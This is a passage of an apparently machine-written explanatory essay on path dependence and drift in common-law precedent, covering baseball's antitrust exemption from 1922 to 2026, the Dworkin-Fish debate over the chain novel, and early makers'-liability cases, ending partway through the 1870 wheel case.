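# Path dependence and drift in bodies of precedent, from common-law courts to AI case repositories

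## Precedent, path dependence and drift: the ideas needed

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, judges decide new cases partly by comparing them with old ones. A precedent is an earlier decision that a later judge ought either to follow or to give a reason for not following. Since each decision can become a precedent for the next, case law builds up gradually and can produce rules that nobody chose. Social scientists use the term path dependence when early decisions set the course of later ones, so that today's rule depends on which disputes happened to reach a court first. Drift occurs when a long series of small, defensible steps carries the law far from the statute or rule that judges still claim to apply. Both can happen wherever people store judged examples and decide new ones by comparison, including in the case repositories that some researchers have proposed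 for guiding AI systems.

### How a precedent binds

The holding in a judge's written opinion, the ruling on a point of law that settled the case, binds later courts. Remarks made in passing, which lawyers call obiter dicta, may persuade a later court but do not bind it.

In 1922, for instance, the US Supreme Court unanimously held that the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, did not apply to professional baseball because staging ball games was not commerce among the states. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the Court, added that a law firm does not engage in such commerce when it sends a member to argue a case in another state. No law firm was a party, and the baseball leagues would have won without the remark, so by the usual test it was dictum. In 1944 a dissenting Chief Justice still cited the case for its point about the practice of law, as Justice Harry Blackmun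 recounted in *Flood v. Kuhn* (1972), a later Supreme Court case about baseball.

Courts disagree about what separates a holding from a dictum. Most treat a statement as a holding only if the outcome depended on it, but Tyler (2020), in *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent*, found that several state courts and one federal court of appeals count any ruling that expressly resolves an issue in the case. The same opinion therefore creates more binding law in some courts than in others. Later judges may also come to treat a dictum as a holding, as the bibliographic essay *Analogy & Metaphor* (2011) points out. The law then changes slightly without any judge having decided to change it.

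Stare decisis is the practice of standing by earlier decisions even when the present judge would have decided otherwise. It affects the outcome only when the judge disagrees with the old decision, since a judge who agrees would reach the same result anyway. Oona Hathaway's *Path Dependence in the Law* describes how it works: decisions of higher courts bind lower ones, courts give significant weight to their own past decisions, and they look to non-binding decisions as persuasive authority. In 1970, Judge Henry Friendly, sitting on a federal appeals court, followed the 1922 baseball ruling even though he wrote that it "was not one of Mr. Justice Holmes' happiest days".

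A judge who does not want to follow a precedent can try to distinguish it, which means declining to apply it because the new case differs in a way that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* separates following a decision because the two cases are the same from following it because they are similar. No two cases are the same in every respect, so a judge can nearly always find a difference, and someone has to decide which respects count. At least if precedents lay down rules, the later court may not narrow the old rule so far as to imply that the earlier case was wrong. To reject the earlier decision, the court has to overrule it, replacing the old rule with a new one, and only the court that made the rule or a higher court can do so.

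### Why likeness does not carry along a chain

In a chain of analogy, judges justify each decision by its likeness to the one before. Suppose that every case has ten features. The first case has features 1 to 10, the second has features 2 to 11, the third has features 3 to 12, and so on. Each case shares nine features with the one before it, but the third shares only eight with the first, the sixth shares five, and the eleventh shares none.

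A court that requires nine shared features will apply the original ruling to all ten successors if it compares each new case with the most recent one, but will stop at the third case if it compares each with the first.

This is a worst case, because each step removes a different original feature. If each step replaced one of the ten features at random, some steps would replace a feature that was already new, and on average about three and a half of the original ten would survive ten steps (10 × 0.9¹⁰). The cases would still grow less like the original, but more slowly. A fixed list of features that every case must have would prevent this, and a well-drafted holding is supposed to supply one. But later judges have to decide whether their own facts fit the holding's words. If they decide by looking at the facts the last court accepted, they are again comparing each case with the one before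 it, which allows the same drift.

### What drift measures

Most chains of this kind start from an anchor text, which is a statute, a constitution or some other written principle. Direct reading is how a person would decide a case from that text alone. Drift is a gap between direct reading and actual decisions that builds up over many decisions without being announced in any one of them. This excludes changes such as a legislature amending a statute or a court openly overruling itself, because anyone can see where and when they happened.

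In principle, one could measure the gap between a statute and its case law by giving a careful reader the statute and a hundred disputes, then comparing the reader's answers with what the courts did. If they differ on 25, the gap looks large, but it looks less so if two careful readers, neither of whom has seen the case law, differ from each other on 20.

A deeper problem is that the reader changes too. Holmes appealed in 1922 to the "commonly accepted use" of the words "trade or commerce", and thought it obvious that a ball game fell outside it. Fifty years later Blackmun wrote, as if it were equally obvious, that professional baseball is a business and engages in interstate commerce. The words of the statute had not changed, but a reader in 1972 had lived with broadcast sport and with three decades of Supreme Court decisions that widened the idea of commerce, and could hardly read the Act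 as if none of that had happened. So any measurement of drift compares the case law with a reading of the text that has itself changed, partly because of the case law. Trying to reconstruct how a reader would have understood the text when it was new produces another contestable interpretation.

Drift is not necessarily bad. Legislators cannot foresee every situation, and judges may learn from deciding cases one at a time. Gillette (2000), in *The Path Dependence of the Law*, says one drawback of precedent is that it limits judges' capacity to adjust to new conditions. Zywicki, in *The Rise and Fall of Efficiency in the Common Law*, goes further and lists "weak precedent" among the features that encouraged the old common law to produce efficient rules. On that view, a body of law that never changed would be worrying. Even when drift improves the law, one can still ask who had the authority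 to change it and whether anyone had a chance to object as it changed.

### Path dependence and lock-in

Path dependence comes from economics. The economic historian Douglas Puffert defines it as the dependence of outcomes on the path of previous outcomes, rather than simply on current conditions. His favourite example is railway gauge, the distance between the rails. More than half of the world's routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, although engineers have mostly preferred a broader one. George Stephenson, who built the early British lines, had used that gauge on coal tramways near Newcastle and kept it. Later railways copied it so that their trains could run on their neighbours' track.

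The economist W. Brian Arthur reduced the mechanism to a small model. People arrive one at a time and choose between two techniques, A and B. At the start, some people get a benefit of 10 from A and 8 from B, while the others get 8 from A and 10 from B. Every ten previous adoptions of a technique add 1 to its benefit. Once A is more than twenty adoptions ahead, even the people who initially preferred B do better with A, so everyone chooses A from then on. If a few more people who preferred B had happened to arrive early, B could have won instead.

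In that version neither result is better overall. Arthur also built a version in which the wrong technique wins. A gives everybody a return of 10 at first and B only 4, but B's return rises by 3 for every ten adoptions, while A's rises by 1. Each newcomer sensibly chooses A. After ninety adoptions A's return is 19, but B's would be 31 if people had chosen it instead.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that real people will avoid the bad outcome if they can foresee it and can coordinate. The owner of B, for example, could sell it below cost to the first customers and recover the money later. Where nobody does this, they argued, switching probably costs more than it is worth. Puffert answers that the interesting cases are usually ones where nobody could foresee the outcome.

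The objection seems weaker for courts than for markets. Judges take cases in the order litigants bring them, most litigants care about winning their own case, and nobody owns a legal rule the way a firm owns a product. Unlike Arthur's customers, though, courts have a legislature that can move everyone to a new rule at once. The legislature may not act, and the result can then be lock-in, where an early decision persists although few would now choose it.

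### Baseball and the antitrust laws, 1922 to 1972

The 1922 case, *Federal Baseball*, began when the Baltimore club of a failed rival league sued the two major leagues for damages. The club argued that organised baseball was a large money-making business whose teams had to cross state lines to play. Holmes replied that the essential thing was the exhibition, which took place within one state, so the travel was "a mere incident". This was disputable even then, because the club could point to Holmes's own 1905 opinion, which treated cattle shipments as interstate commerce even though the cattle stopped at stockyards to be sold.

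The law of commerce had changed greatly by the time the question returned to the Court. In *Toolson* (1953) the Court nevertheless affirmed the exemption in a single paragraph, "without re-examination of the underlying issues". Congress had known about the ruling for thirty years and left it alone, the business had grown up in reliance on it, and overruling it would have applied the law retroactively. The justices wrote that Congress should make any changes that were needed.

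Other businesses then asked for the same treatment, but the Court refused theatre producers and boxing promoters in 1955 and professional football in 1957. Justice Felix Frankfurter dissented in the boxing case because he could not find "a single differentiating factor" between baseball and other sporting exhibitions that was relevant to the Sherman Act. In the football case, *Radovich*, the majority more or less conceded the point, writing that if they were considering baseball for the first time, they "would have no doubts". But only baseball already had such a ruling, so they kept the precedent and declined to extend it.

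This is an odd way to distinguish football from baseball, because it rests on the existence of the earlier decision and has little to do with either game.

Curt Flood's lawsuit tested the precedent again. In 1969 the St. Louis Cardinals traded Flood, a centre fielder, to Philadelphia. Under baseball's reserve system, a player belonged to the club that first signed him until it traded or released him or he retired. Flood refused to go and sued, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him by five votes to three. Blackmun, writing for the majority, called baseball's antitrust exemption "an exception and an anomaly" and "an aberration confined to baseball", but kept it. The exemption was fifty years old, and the Court had recognised it in five consecutive cases. Since 1953 Congress had considered more than fifty bills on the subject without subjecting the reserve system to the antitrust laws.

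This is an almost pure case of lock-in, and it shows why path dependence and drift need separate names. The gap between baseball's exemption and a direct reading of the Act opened because the exemption stayed the same for half a century while the law around it changed. The majority also openly acknowledged the gap, which does not happen in drift. Conversely, a body of law can drift without being path dependent, if every order of cases would have led judges to the same distant rule.

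### Three ways in which the past steers the law

Hathaway divides path dependence into three strands, drawn from economics, biology and rational choice theory. The baseball cases and the law around them illustrate all three.

The first is increasing returns, the mechanism in Arthur's model, in which each decision makes the next more likely to take the same form. After 1922 the lower courts rejected repeated challenges on the authority of *Federal Baseball*, while the clubs signed contracts and built a business on it, so overruling it became more disruptive every year. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting in *Flood*, pointed out a political version of the same effect. There were only about 600 major-league players, and by exempting only baseball, the Court had cut them off from other athletes who might have joined them in lobbying Congress. The Court had then treated Congress's inaction as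 consent.

Evolutionary path dependence concerns how change happens. Hathaway borrows from biology the idea of long quiet periods broken by sudden bursts of change, in which each new form still has to develop out of the old one. The meaning of interstate commerce changed this way. The narrow reading in an 1895 case held for decades, until a cluster of decisions in the 1940s widened federal power to cover almost any national industry. The judges reinterpreted the phrase they had inherited, but they left some older rulings in place, including the one on baseball. In his own dissent in *Flood*, Justice William Douglas called that ruling "a derelict in the stream of the law". He had joined the *Toolson* opinion in 1953 and wrote that he had lived to regret it.

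Sequencing is the third strand: where several people choose among competing alternatives one step at a time, the order of the steps can settle the result. Baseball reached the Supreme Court in 1922, under the narrow view of commerce. Football arrived in 1957, under the broad one. Had they come in the opposite order, football might well have had the exemption and baseball the lawsuits. (Formal models of courts bound by precedent prove that order can matter in this way.)

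Hathaway concludes that, other things being equal, courts should consider relaxing stare decisis where they expect path dependence to be especially harmful. She adds that this would give a theoretical basis to judges' existing practice of relying on some categories of precedent more heavily than others.

*Flood* looks like a good candidate. Hardly anyone on the Court defended the 1922 reasoning, and even Chief Justice Warren Burger, who voted with the majority, had "grave reservations" about *Toolson*. The majority's best argument for keeping the exemption was that many people had arranged their affairs around it. Marshall replied that the Court could overrule it for the future only. To the argument from Congress's silence, Douglas replied that Congress had also declined to pass bills exempting professional sports in general, so its inaction could support either side. These replies seem strong,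 and it is hard to see what would have been lost by adopting them, apart from the principle that Congress should correct the Court's mistakes.

The proposal is harder to defend as a general policy. Gillette notes that precedent exists partly to restrain judges with idiosyncratic preferences and to let people predict the consequences of what they do. A judge who may relax the doctrine whenever it seems to do serious harm regains much of the freedom to act on those preferences. He also suspects that precedent makes changes in the world harder to notice, because a judge who sees nothing new in a case has little need to justify the decision. If so, the harm will be hardest to estimate for the most settled rules, where an estimate is most needed.

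*Path Dependence and Legal Development* (Bell, 2013) suggests predicting which rules will resist change by looking at how deeply each is "embedded", meaning how many other parts of the law depend on it. Baseball's antitrust exemption fits this poorly if one counts only legal doctrines, because very little other law rested on it and the Court had gone out of its way to keep it that way. An industry and a standing disagreement about whose job it was to act kept the exemption in place. Bell's account does allow for the structure of institutions, which seems to have mattered most here.

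### The exemption since *Flood*

In 1998 the Curt Flood Act ended baseball's antitrust exemption for the employment of major-league players, but left the law on minor leagues, franchises and broadcasting as it was. In 2020 Major League Baseball cut the number of minor-league clubs tied to its teams. Two of the excluded clubs sued, but the exemption stood in their way. They told the Supreme Court that 40 clubs had lost their affiliations, according to The New Republic's *The Supreme Court May Overturn the Error That Made Major League Baseball Rich*. The Court never ruled, because the parties settled in 2023. Deubert (2025), in *Decision in Cangrejeros Means Baseball’s Antitrust Exemption Nears Possible Supreme Court Review*, counts that settlement among the ways the exemption has escaped review. So a precedent can have something like an owner, a party that benefits from it and can pay to settle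 a case that threatens it.

The reasons for the exemption have changed more than the exemption itself. In 1922 the Court held that baseball was not interstate commerce. In 1953 it said that Congress had not intended to cover baseball, and attributed this view to the 1922 decision, although Holmes had argued something else there. By 1972 the majority was also citing the game's "unique characteristics and needs". Gillette quotes a complaint Holmes made before he wrote the baseball opinion, about legal traditions that acquire "a new and broader scope than it had when it had a meaning".

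The change of reasons affected a federal appeals court decision in July 2025. The owner of a team in Puerto Rico's professional league had lost his club after a quarrel with the league and sued under the antitrust laws. He argued that the exemption protected only Major League Baseball, which had relied on it. The court disagreed. Chief Judge David Barron wrote that the precedents defined the exemption by an activity, giving exhibitions of baseball, and that *Flood* had rested on the sport's characteristics and Congress's acceptance as well as on stare decisis. A *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case, *Cangrejeros de Santurce Baseball Club, LLC v. Liga de Béisbol Profesional*, objects that this was the first extension of the exemption beyond Major League Baseball and its affiliates. It argues that "business of baseball" meant the reserve system and the leagues built around it, and that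 a court that drops this context has no principled place to stop. College baseball could be next if the law comes to treat the players as employees. Whoever is right about the old cases, the decision shows how a chain of analogy starts, with a court taking words from one setting and applying them to a similar one.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026 (SCOTUSblog, *Cangrejeros de Santurce v. Liga de Béisbol*). Declining a case leaves the decision below in force but does not endorse it. In November 2026 Senators Dick Durbin and Mike Lee introduced a bill to repeal what is left of the exemption, with the support of the players' union (Flashscore, *MLB players union backs new bill to repeal old antitrust exemption*). The same month a federal judge in Puerto Rico allowed the former owner's claims under local antitrust law to proceed (Briseño, 2026, *PR Baseball League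 Can't Block Local Antitrust Claims*). For now, the Puerto Rican league is exempt from federal antitrust law but still has to defend itself under Puerto Rican antitrust law.

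## Dworkin's chain novel and Fish's objection

Critics of the Puerto Rican decision say the court took a phrase from the old baseball cases without asking what those cases were about. One remedy would be for judges to read all the earlier decisions together and ask what they mean as a whole. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin built a theory of judging on this idea and explained it by comparing the law to a novel with many authors.

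### One book, many authors

In an extract from his essay "Law as Interpretation" published in Critical Inquiry (1982), Dworkin argued that lawyers who state the law are interpreting legal history, which takes some description and some evaluation. The statement that a will in Illinois needs three witnesses seems true simply because the legislature enacted words to that effect. But lawyers can disagree about whether an untested affirmative action plan is constitutional even when they all know exactly what the Constitution says and what the courts have decided, so they can't just be reporting history. Nor are they just saying what they would like, since a lawyer can think the plan constitutional and regret it.

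Dworkin (1982), in *Natural Law Revisited*, imagined a group of novelists who draw lots for the order in which they will write a novel together. The first writes an opening chapter and sends it to the second, who adds a chapter and sends both to the third, and so on. Each has to make the novel the best it can be, and to aim at one unified novel rather than a set of short stories whose characters share names. So every novelist after the first has to decide what the characters are really like and what the book is about before adding to it.

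A judge with a new case is in roughly the same position. The judge reads what earlier judges did, forms an opinion of what they have done collectively, and continues it. The judge replaces the novelist's aesthetic standard of success with a political one, under which the best reading of the old decisions is the one that brings them closest to the ideals of a just legal system.

### Two readings of Scrooge

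Suppose the chapters that reach an author well down the chain are the first part of *A Christmas Carol*. The author considers whether Scrooge is wicked by nature or was born good and corrupted by capitalist society. If the pages about his early life rule out inborn wickedness, the author must adopt the second reading. If both readings fit the text equally well, the author should pick the one that makes the better book, which will probably depend on whether the author thinks people like Scrooge are born bad or become bad.

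Dworkin then makes the case harder by supposing that the author thinks the born-bad reading is much truer to human nature, but that a few incidents in the chapters fit it poorly. To adopt it, the author has to treat those incidents as mistakes in the plot. The author must therefore decide whether the book is better with a deeper theme and some mistakes, or with a shallower theme and fewer mistakes. Dworkin offers no formula for this and says only that the author can think about it and come to a view.

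Dworkin leaves the example there, but it can be extended. Suppose the author chooses the born-bad reading and writes a chapter in which Scrooge meets the ghosts, promises to reform, and is cheating his clerk again by New Year. The next author would have preferred the other reading, which is still possible but now involves one more mistake, because the relapse has to be explained away. After a few more chapters like this, it may not be possible at all. If the two authors had written in the opposite order, the book might have ended much as Dickens ended it. This is path dependence, and it arises even though everyone has followed the instructions.

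### Fit, justification and integrity

Dworkin's theory applies two tests to a reading of the record. The first is fit, or how much of the record the reading can account for. The second is justification, or how just the record looks under that reading.

Dworkin's legal example concerns people who suffer emotional harm when a careless driver injures a relative. One can read the past awards as resting on the principle that anyone in the area of physical danger may recover damages, or on the wider principle that anyone whose emotional harm was foreseeable may do so. In *McLoughlin v O'Brian* (1982), an English case he discusses in *Law's Empire* (1986), a mother was at home when her family's car crashed. She heard about it two hours later and went to the hospital, where she saw her injured husband and children and learned that one daughter was dead. She has a good claim only under the wider principle.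 If both principles fit the earlier cases well enough, Dworkin's judge chooses the one that better respects the rights of injured people. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found for the mother.

The test of fit can also force judges to accept law they dislike. Dworkin says that a judge who believes in consumers' rights cannot find a strong principle of consumer protection in a long, unbroken string of decisions for the makers of defective products. Reading the cases that way would make the earlier judges look cynical or incoherent. The judge may have to concede that the jurisdiction's law has rejected the principle.

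Dworkin leaves each judge to settle, through a working theory, how closely a reading must fit earlier decisions. Some judges will accept a reading only if earlier judges gave similar reasons, while others require only that it match the results. A judge of the second kind could accept the economic view that accident law exists to reduce the total cost of accidents, even if no earlier opinion mentions such a purpose. The looser test lets judges change the reasons behind a line of cases while keeping every result, much as the Supreme Court did with baseball between 1922 and 1972.

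In *Law's Empire*, Dworkin called his ideal "law as integrity". Levenbook's 1986 review of the book, *The Sustained Dworkin*, quotes his account of what this ideal requires of judges. They should treat the community's public standards, as far as possible, as expressing a coherent set of principles, and should look for implicit standards "between and beneath the explicit ones". This might alarm someone worried about drift, because faithfulness to the law then regularly takes a judge past what anybody has enacted or decided. Dworkin limits the risk in cases that a statute unambiguously settles, where he expects a conscientious judge who follows his ideal to reach the same decision as anyone else.

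### What happens as the chain grows

*Law's Empire* divides interpretation into three stages, which Christie sets out in a 1987 review, *Dworkin's "Empire"*. The interpreter first identifies the rules and standards that make up the practice, then settles on a general justification for them, and finally adjusts the sense of what the practice requires to better serve that justification. In a chain of judges, one judge's third-stage adjustments become part of the material the next judge starts from.

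Dworkin knew this and didn't see it as a fault. In *Law's Empire*, he described drift in the rules of courtesy, a practice that changes dramatically even though each step interprets what the previous step achieved.

Reading the whole chain still protects against the crudest kind of drift. In the earlier example of eleven cases with shifting features, a judge who reads them all can see that the first and last have nothing in common. But the first case is only one of eleven, and after a hundred decisions it is one of a hundred. A judge can then ignore the first case and still reach an interpretation that fits the record very well.

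Suppose, for example, that judges will accept a reading only if it fits at least 70 per cent of all past decisions. The first ten decisions all fit an original reading. A second reading fits seven of them, and judges come to see it as more just, so they adopt it and decide the next ten cases accordingly. A third reading fits only five of the first ten decisions, so it was initially ruled out, but it fits nine of the next ten. It now fits 14 of the 20 decisions, which meets the 70 per cent threshold.

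| Reading | First ten decisions | Next ten decisions | All twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 6 | 16 (80%) |
| Second | 7 | 10 | 17 (85%) |
| Third | 5 | 9 | 14 (70%) |

The third reading now passes, and a judge who finds it more just than the others may adopt it, although it conflicts with half the decisions that began the series. Every judge has read all the earlier decisions and followed the 70 per cent rule.

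The process slows down as the record grows. With ten decisions on record, a reading that fits half of them needs seven favourable new decisions to reach 70 per cent. With a hundred on record, it needs 67. A judge who looks only at the last ten decisions would accept the same reading after about four favourable decisions, however long the record is. So reading the whole chain slows drift, considerably in a mature body of law, but doesn't stop it.

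Dworkin would not have wanted judges to count like this. He thought a threshold of fit was useful only as a rough rule of thumb, and said that a reading far superior in substance may deserve a less stringent test, which would speed up drift again. He also left each judge to decide how far a reading is better for matching later decisions rather than earlier ones. If recent decisions count for much more, the judge with the long memory behaves almost like the judge who reads only the last ten. Giving extra weight to the earliest decisions would tend to keep later readings closer to where the chain began.

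### Treating past decisions as mistakes

Dworkin doesn't require an interpretation to fit every past decision, and he lets judges set some aside as mistakes. He imagines a jurisdiction whose courts have always held that clients may not sue their lawyers for negligence. A judge there thinks the rule is unjust and inconsistent with the law that allows such claims against doctors and accountants. Others defend the rule by arguing that lawyers owe duties to the courts, so it would be unfair to hold them to a legal duty of care to clients as well, but the judge rejects this principle.

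If the judge accepts that the law contains this principle, the record looks coherent but includes a principle the judge believes is wrong. The judge can instead call the whole line of cases a mistake and overrule it, but that means saying that past judges acted without principle, and treating the lawyer who loses today differently from all the lawyers before. The judge has to decide which flaw is worse. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Dworkin had also allowed a middle course, in which a mistaken decision keeps its authority over its own subject but loses its power to influence other cases. The Supreme Court treated the baseball ruling roughly this way when it refused to extend it to football.

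This method works well against a stray decision, which stands out from the rest of the chain, but much less well against drift, where each late decision agrees with its neighbours. Levenbook finds two grounds in *Law's Empire* for rejecting part of the record as a mistake. One is that it conflicts with the justification for the rest, and after a long drift the decisions in conflict may well be the early ones. In the table above, a judge who adopts the third reading has to reject as mistakes five of the first ten decisions but only one of the next ten. Doing so would complete the drift and remove some of the evidence that it had happened.

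The other ground is injustice. A judge who finds the later law unjust could use this ground to return to the original rule, but a judge who finds the original rule unjust could use it to depart from that rule sooner, so it doesn't particularly favor restoration. Levenbook adds that Dworkin seems to allow any part of the record to be rejected. She also doubts that the method counts as interpretation, arguing that someone who strikes lines from a play because it is better without them has improved the play but not interpreted it.

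*Dworkin Does Dallas*, a Legal Planet blog post from the week after Dworkin's death in 2013, applies the chain novel to the soap opera *Dallas*. The show's producers killed off Bobby Ewing when the actor left, then brought him back the following season by revealing that his wife had dreamed his death. The post argues that if this counts as fitting the story so far, almost anything does. However, the writers did restore the story to an earlier state, which is what undoing drift would require. They did so by openly discarding everything in between, and one commenter said he never watched the show again.

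*Did Dworkin Ever Answer the Crits?* raises a related problem from the Critical Legal Studies movement, a group of left-wing legal scholars who thought the law was full of contradictions. To answer them, Dworkin has to argue that a resourceful enough interpreter can make the legal materials coherent. But the more resourceful the interpreter, the less likely anyone is to see a clash between old and new decisions as a sign of trouble.

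### Fish's objection

The literary theorist Stanley Fish attacked the chain novel in "Working on the Chain Gang" (1982), mainly disputing Dworkin's claim that the authors have less freedom as the book goes on. As Partisan Review (1984) summarised it, Dworkin held that only broad ideas of genre limit the first author, while the twelfth or thirteenth has little choice about the plot.

Fish thought this was wrong about both the first author and the last. He argued that the first author is already constrained, because nobody can begin a novel without a detailed sense of what novels are and what would count as beginning one. The last author has far more pages to take into account, but they don't settle how to read them. Levinson (1984) explains that for Fish there is no science of interpretation that would let an outsider predict the last author's reading. The thirteenth chapter could go somewhere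 that none of the earlier authors expected.

Fish also argued that the chain itself is a product of interpretation, and that a judge interprets the present case and its history together. A judge needs some idea of what the new case is about to know which old cases are relevant. The mother's case in *McLoughlin* belongs to one chain if it is about witnesses to accidents, and to another if it is about how far a careless driver's responsibility extends.

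Dworkin and Fish also disagreed about whether an Agatha Christie mystery could be interpreted as a philosophical novel about the meaning of death. Dworkin said it could not, because too much of the book would become incidental to that theme. Fish cited academic critics who treat Christie as a major writer and discuss her work in much that way.

If Fish is right, the table above is less solid than it looks, because saying that a reading fits 14 of 20 decisions is itself an interpretation of those decisions. This seems correct, although lawyers with the same training will often agree on the count. Fish thought that this shared training, rather than the old cases themselves, constrains how lawyers read the cases. It follows that the law can drift without any new decisions, when a new generation of lawyers reads the same cases with different assumptions. The change in the idea of "commerce" between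 Holmes's day and Blackmun's seems to be partly drift of this kind.

### What the exchange settled

Dworkin used the title of his reply to ask people to stop talking about objectivity. According to Levinson, he said he had set out to describe interpretation, not to prove that interpretive judgments are objective, and he dismissed the issue of objectivity as a kind of fake. He accepted that different people may read the same material in radically different ways. He cared about the difference between interpreting something and inventing something, and he argued that Fish had no way to draw it, or to say why one interpretation is better than another. Christie notes that Dworkin later conceded in *Law's Empire* that interpreters think within a tradition they cannot "wholly" escape. Dworkin kept the word "wholly" because he would not give up the claim that some readings really are better.

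The New Republic's *The Professor's New Clothes*, a review of a later book by Fish, dismisses his denial that anyone has a privileged standpoint as either trivial, if it means that everybody makes assumptions, or wrong, if it means that all views are equally valid. This seems too quick an answer to his point about the chain novel, because one can hold that the last author's training tightly limits the choices and still deny that the number of earlier chapters does.

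Levinson thought that Dworkin and Fish agreed about more than they disputed, since both believed that readers bring their own presuppositions to any text. He also doubted that either expected his theory to change how anyone reads. Fish said outright that his view implies nothing about the content of any particular interpretation. Barzun (2023), in *Clash of the Titans*, agrees that they often talked past each other, but thinks their debate raises a real question about whether ideas matter in explaining what judges decide and how the law changes. He thinks neither man answered it well, because both assumed that a theorist has to stand either inside legal practice or outside it.

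This leaves the practical question about drift open. Dworkin's view implies that judges late in a long line of cases should be more predictable than early ones, while Fish's implies no such trend. Researchers could test this against a real body of decisions, but Dworkin and Fish argued largely over invented and literary examples.

### Judges without a theory of the whole

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, admired the chain novel but thought that judges mostly do something more modest. In *Legal Reasoning and Political Conflict* (1996), he described how they reason by analogy. A judge notices that a new case shares some features with an earlier one, looks for a principle, usually a fairly narrow one, that explains the earlier result, and applies it to the new case. The judge doesn't need a theory of all accident law, let alone of the whole legal system. Edward Levi had given a similar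 account in the 1940s, stressing that legal categories shift as judges use them.

Sunstein saw advantages in this. Judges are busy and have to decide cases on panels with people whose deepest beliefs they don't share. He used the term "incompletely theorized agreements" for cases where people agree on a result, and perhaps on a narrow reason for it, while disagreeing about the foundations. Three judges might all think the mother in *McLoughlin* should win, one because it would deter careless driving, another because it would be fair to victims, and the third because an earlier court had compensated a mother who reached the scene soon after a crash.

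Such a judge is more exposed to drift by small steps. If a mother who arrives at the scene can recover damages, then so can one who arrives at the hospital, and the next claimants will be a relative who identifies a body at the mortuary and one who sees the accident on television. The method does not require a judge to look back to the start of the series. Judges can still refuse to go further, however. In *Alcock v Chief Constable of South Yorkshire Police* (1991), which arose from the fatal crush at the Hillsborough football ground, the House of Lords refused both kinds of claim. Lord Oliver, one of the judges, admitted that he did not find the state of the law logically defensible. A judge committed to integrity would find that hard to accept, and might have felt obliged either to allow the relatives' claims or to rethink the earlier awards.

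Dworkin's judge would probably drift less from one case to the next but can move much further in a single decision. Dworkin says a judge may find an unrecognised principle that unifies the old cases and gives them a new point, and that the result may seem radical. A judge who follows Sunstein rarely has the materials for this, and narrow reasons give later judges less to build on. A large step is easier to see than a series of small ones, but Dworkin's judge presents it as what the law already was, so it may escape the objections that an open overruling would meet.

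In practice the two kinds of judge differ less than this suggests. Dworkin admitted that only Hercules, his imaginary judge with superhuman powers, could justify an entire legal system. Real judges can attempt only a partial justification, covering the decisions that seem immediately relevant. If those are mostly recent decisions, because lawyers cite them most, much of the protection that comes from reading the whole chain disappears.

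Dworkin's example of a radical reinterpretation is an opinion by the judge Benjamin Cardozo, which Dworkin calls the most famous single common-law decision in American jurisprudence. He says Cardozo found the principle on which judges built the modern law of negligence in a variety of older cases. Fish would presumably have asked whether the principle was in those cases before Cardozo read them.

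## Makers' liability to strangers, 1842 to 1916

These cases concern when the maker or supplier of a defective thing must pay a person who is injured by it but did not buy it from him. English judges in 1842 thought he almost never had to. In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, Cardozo (1916) held a car maker liable to a man who had bought his car from a dealer, and wrote as if the older cases had more or less settled the matter. Those cases are few and most of the opinions are short, so anyone can check whether Cardozo found his principle in them or read it into them.

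Edward Levi, a Chicago law professor, made these cases the standard example of legal analogy in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949). In his account, the rule changes as judges apply it to new cases, because a later judge may ignore a fact that an earlier judge thought important.

Levi saw a three-stage pattern in long runs of such cases. Judges first look for a phrase that will cover a group of results, which in the makers' liability cases was "inherently dangerous." The phrase then becomes a fixed category, and judges spend years deciding which new things belong in it. Eventually the category holds so many unlike things that the phrase no longer explains the results, and judges replace it with a wider one.

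### A coach and a jar of poison

In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), a Court of Exchequer case, Wright had agreed with the Postmaster-General to supply a mail coach and keep it in repair. Another contractor, Atkinson, supplied the horses and hired Winterbottom to drive. The coach broke down because of hidden defects, and the fall lamed Winterbottom for life. He had no contract with Wright, and a contract normally gives rights only to the people who made it, a rule lawyers call privity of contract. *Reason and Precedent in the Law*, a philosophical essay, describes the rule as a wall between Wright and the driver.

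Winterbottom's barrister, Peacock, tried to get around this obstacle by comparing the case to an earlier one, *Levy v. Langridge*. In that case, a father had bought a gun for his son to use, the gun injured the son, and the son won damages from the seller. Peacock argued that a coach, like a gun, is dangerous if badly made, and that Wright must have known some coachman would drive it. He asked the judges to imagine an army musket bursting in a soldier's hands.

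The Court of Exchequer rejected Winterbottom's claim. The judges said the gun case was different because the seller had lied about the gun, and nobody accused Wright of lying. Lord Abinger feared "an infinity of actions" by passengers and passers-by, and Baron Alderson thought that if a court went one step beyond the parties to the contract, it might as well go fifty. Baron Rolfe reasoned more narrowly that the only duty in Winterbottom's written claim came from the contract, and that Wright owed that duty to the Postmaster-General.

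The case later came to stand for much more than Rolfe's reason. Winterbottom sued Wright as the supplier who had promised to maintain the coach, and did not claim that Wright had built it. Yet Lord Buckmaster, dissenting in *M'Alister or Donoghue (Pauper) v Stevenson* (1932), took the decision to show that the manufacturer of any article is not liable to a third party.

The first big exception came in *Thomas v Winchester* (1852), decided by New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals. Ruggles's opinion describes how a jar of belladonna, a poison, was labelled as harmless extract of dandelion and passed from the dealer Winchester to one druggist, then to another, and then to Mr Thomas, whose sick wife took it and nearly died. The jury awarded $800, according to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Thomas v. Winchester, 1852*.

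Ruggles accepted the English rule and gave a new example of it. If A builds a wagon and sells it to B, who sells it to C, who hires it out to D, then D cannot sue A when A's gross negligence overturns the wagon. But Ruggles treated the poison differently because Winchester's mistake had put human life in "imminent danger", and was more like handing a loaded gun to a child. Had Mrs Thomas died, the assistant who prepared the jar could have been punished for manslaughter. Ruggles also noted that the druggist who bought the jar from Winchester was in no danger, since he meant to sell its contents. It would be odd if Winchester owed a duty of care only to him.

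His colleague Gardiner voted for the Thomases only because a statute made it a crime to sell belladonna without a poison label.

Ruggles used "imminently dangerous" to describe a careless act, not to sort objects into dangerous and safe ones. The phrase "inherently dangerous" does not appear in his opinion.

### A wheel, a boiler and a scaffold

Hunt began the sorting in *Loop v. Litchfield* (1870). A manufacturer had sold a cast balance wheel for a circular saw after pointing out the wheel's defects to the buyer. Five years later the wheel flew apart and killed a neighbour, Jeremiah Loop, who was using the machine. Loop's family argued that the wheel, like the poison, was a dangerous instrument.

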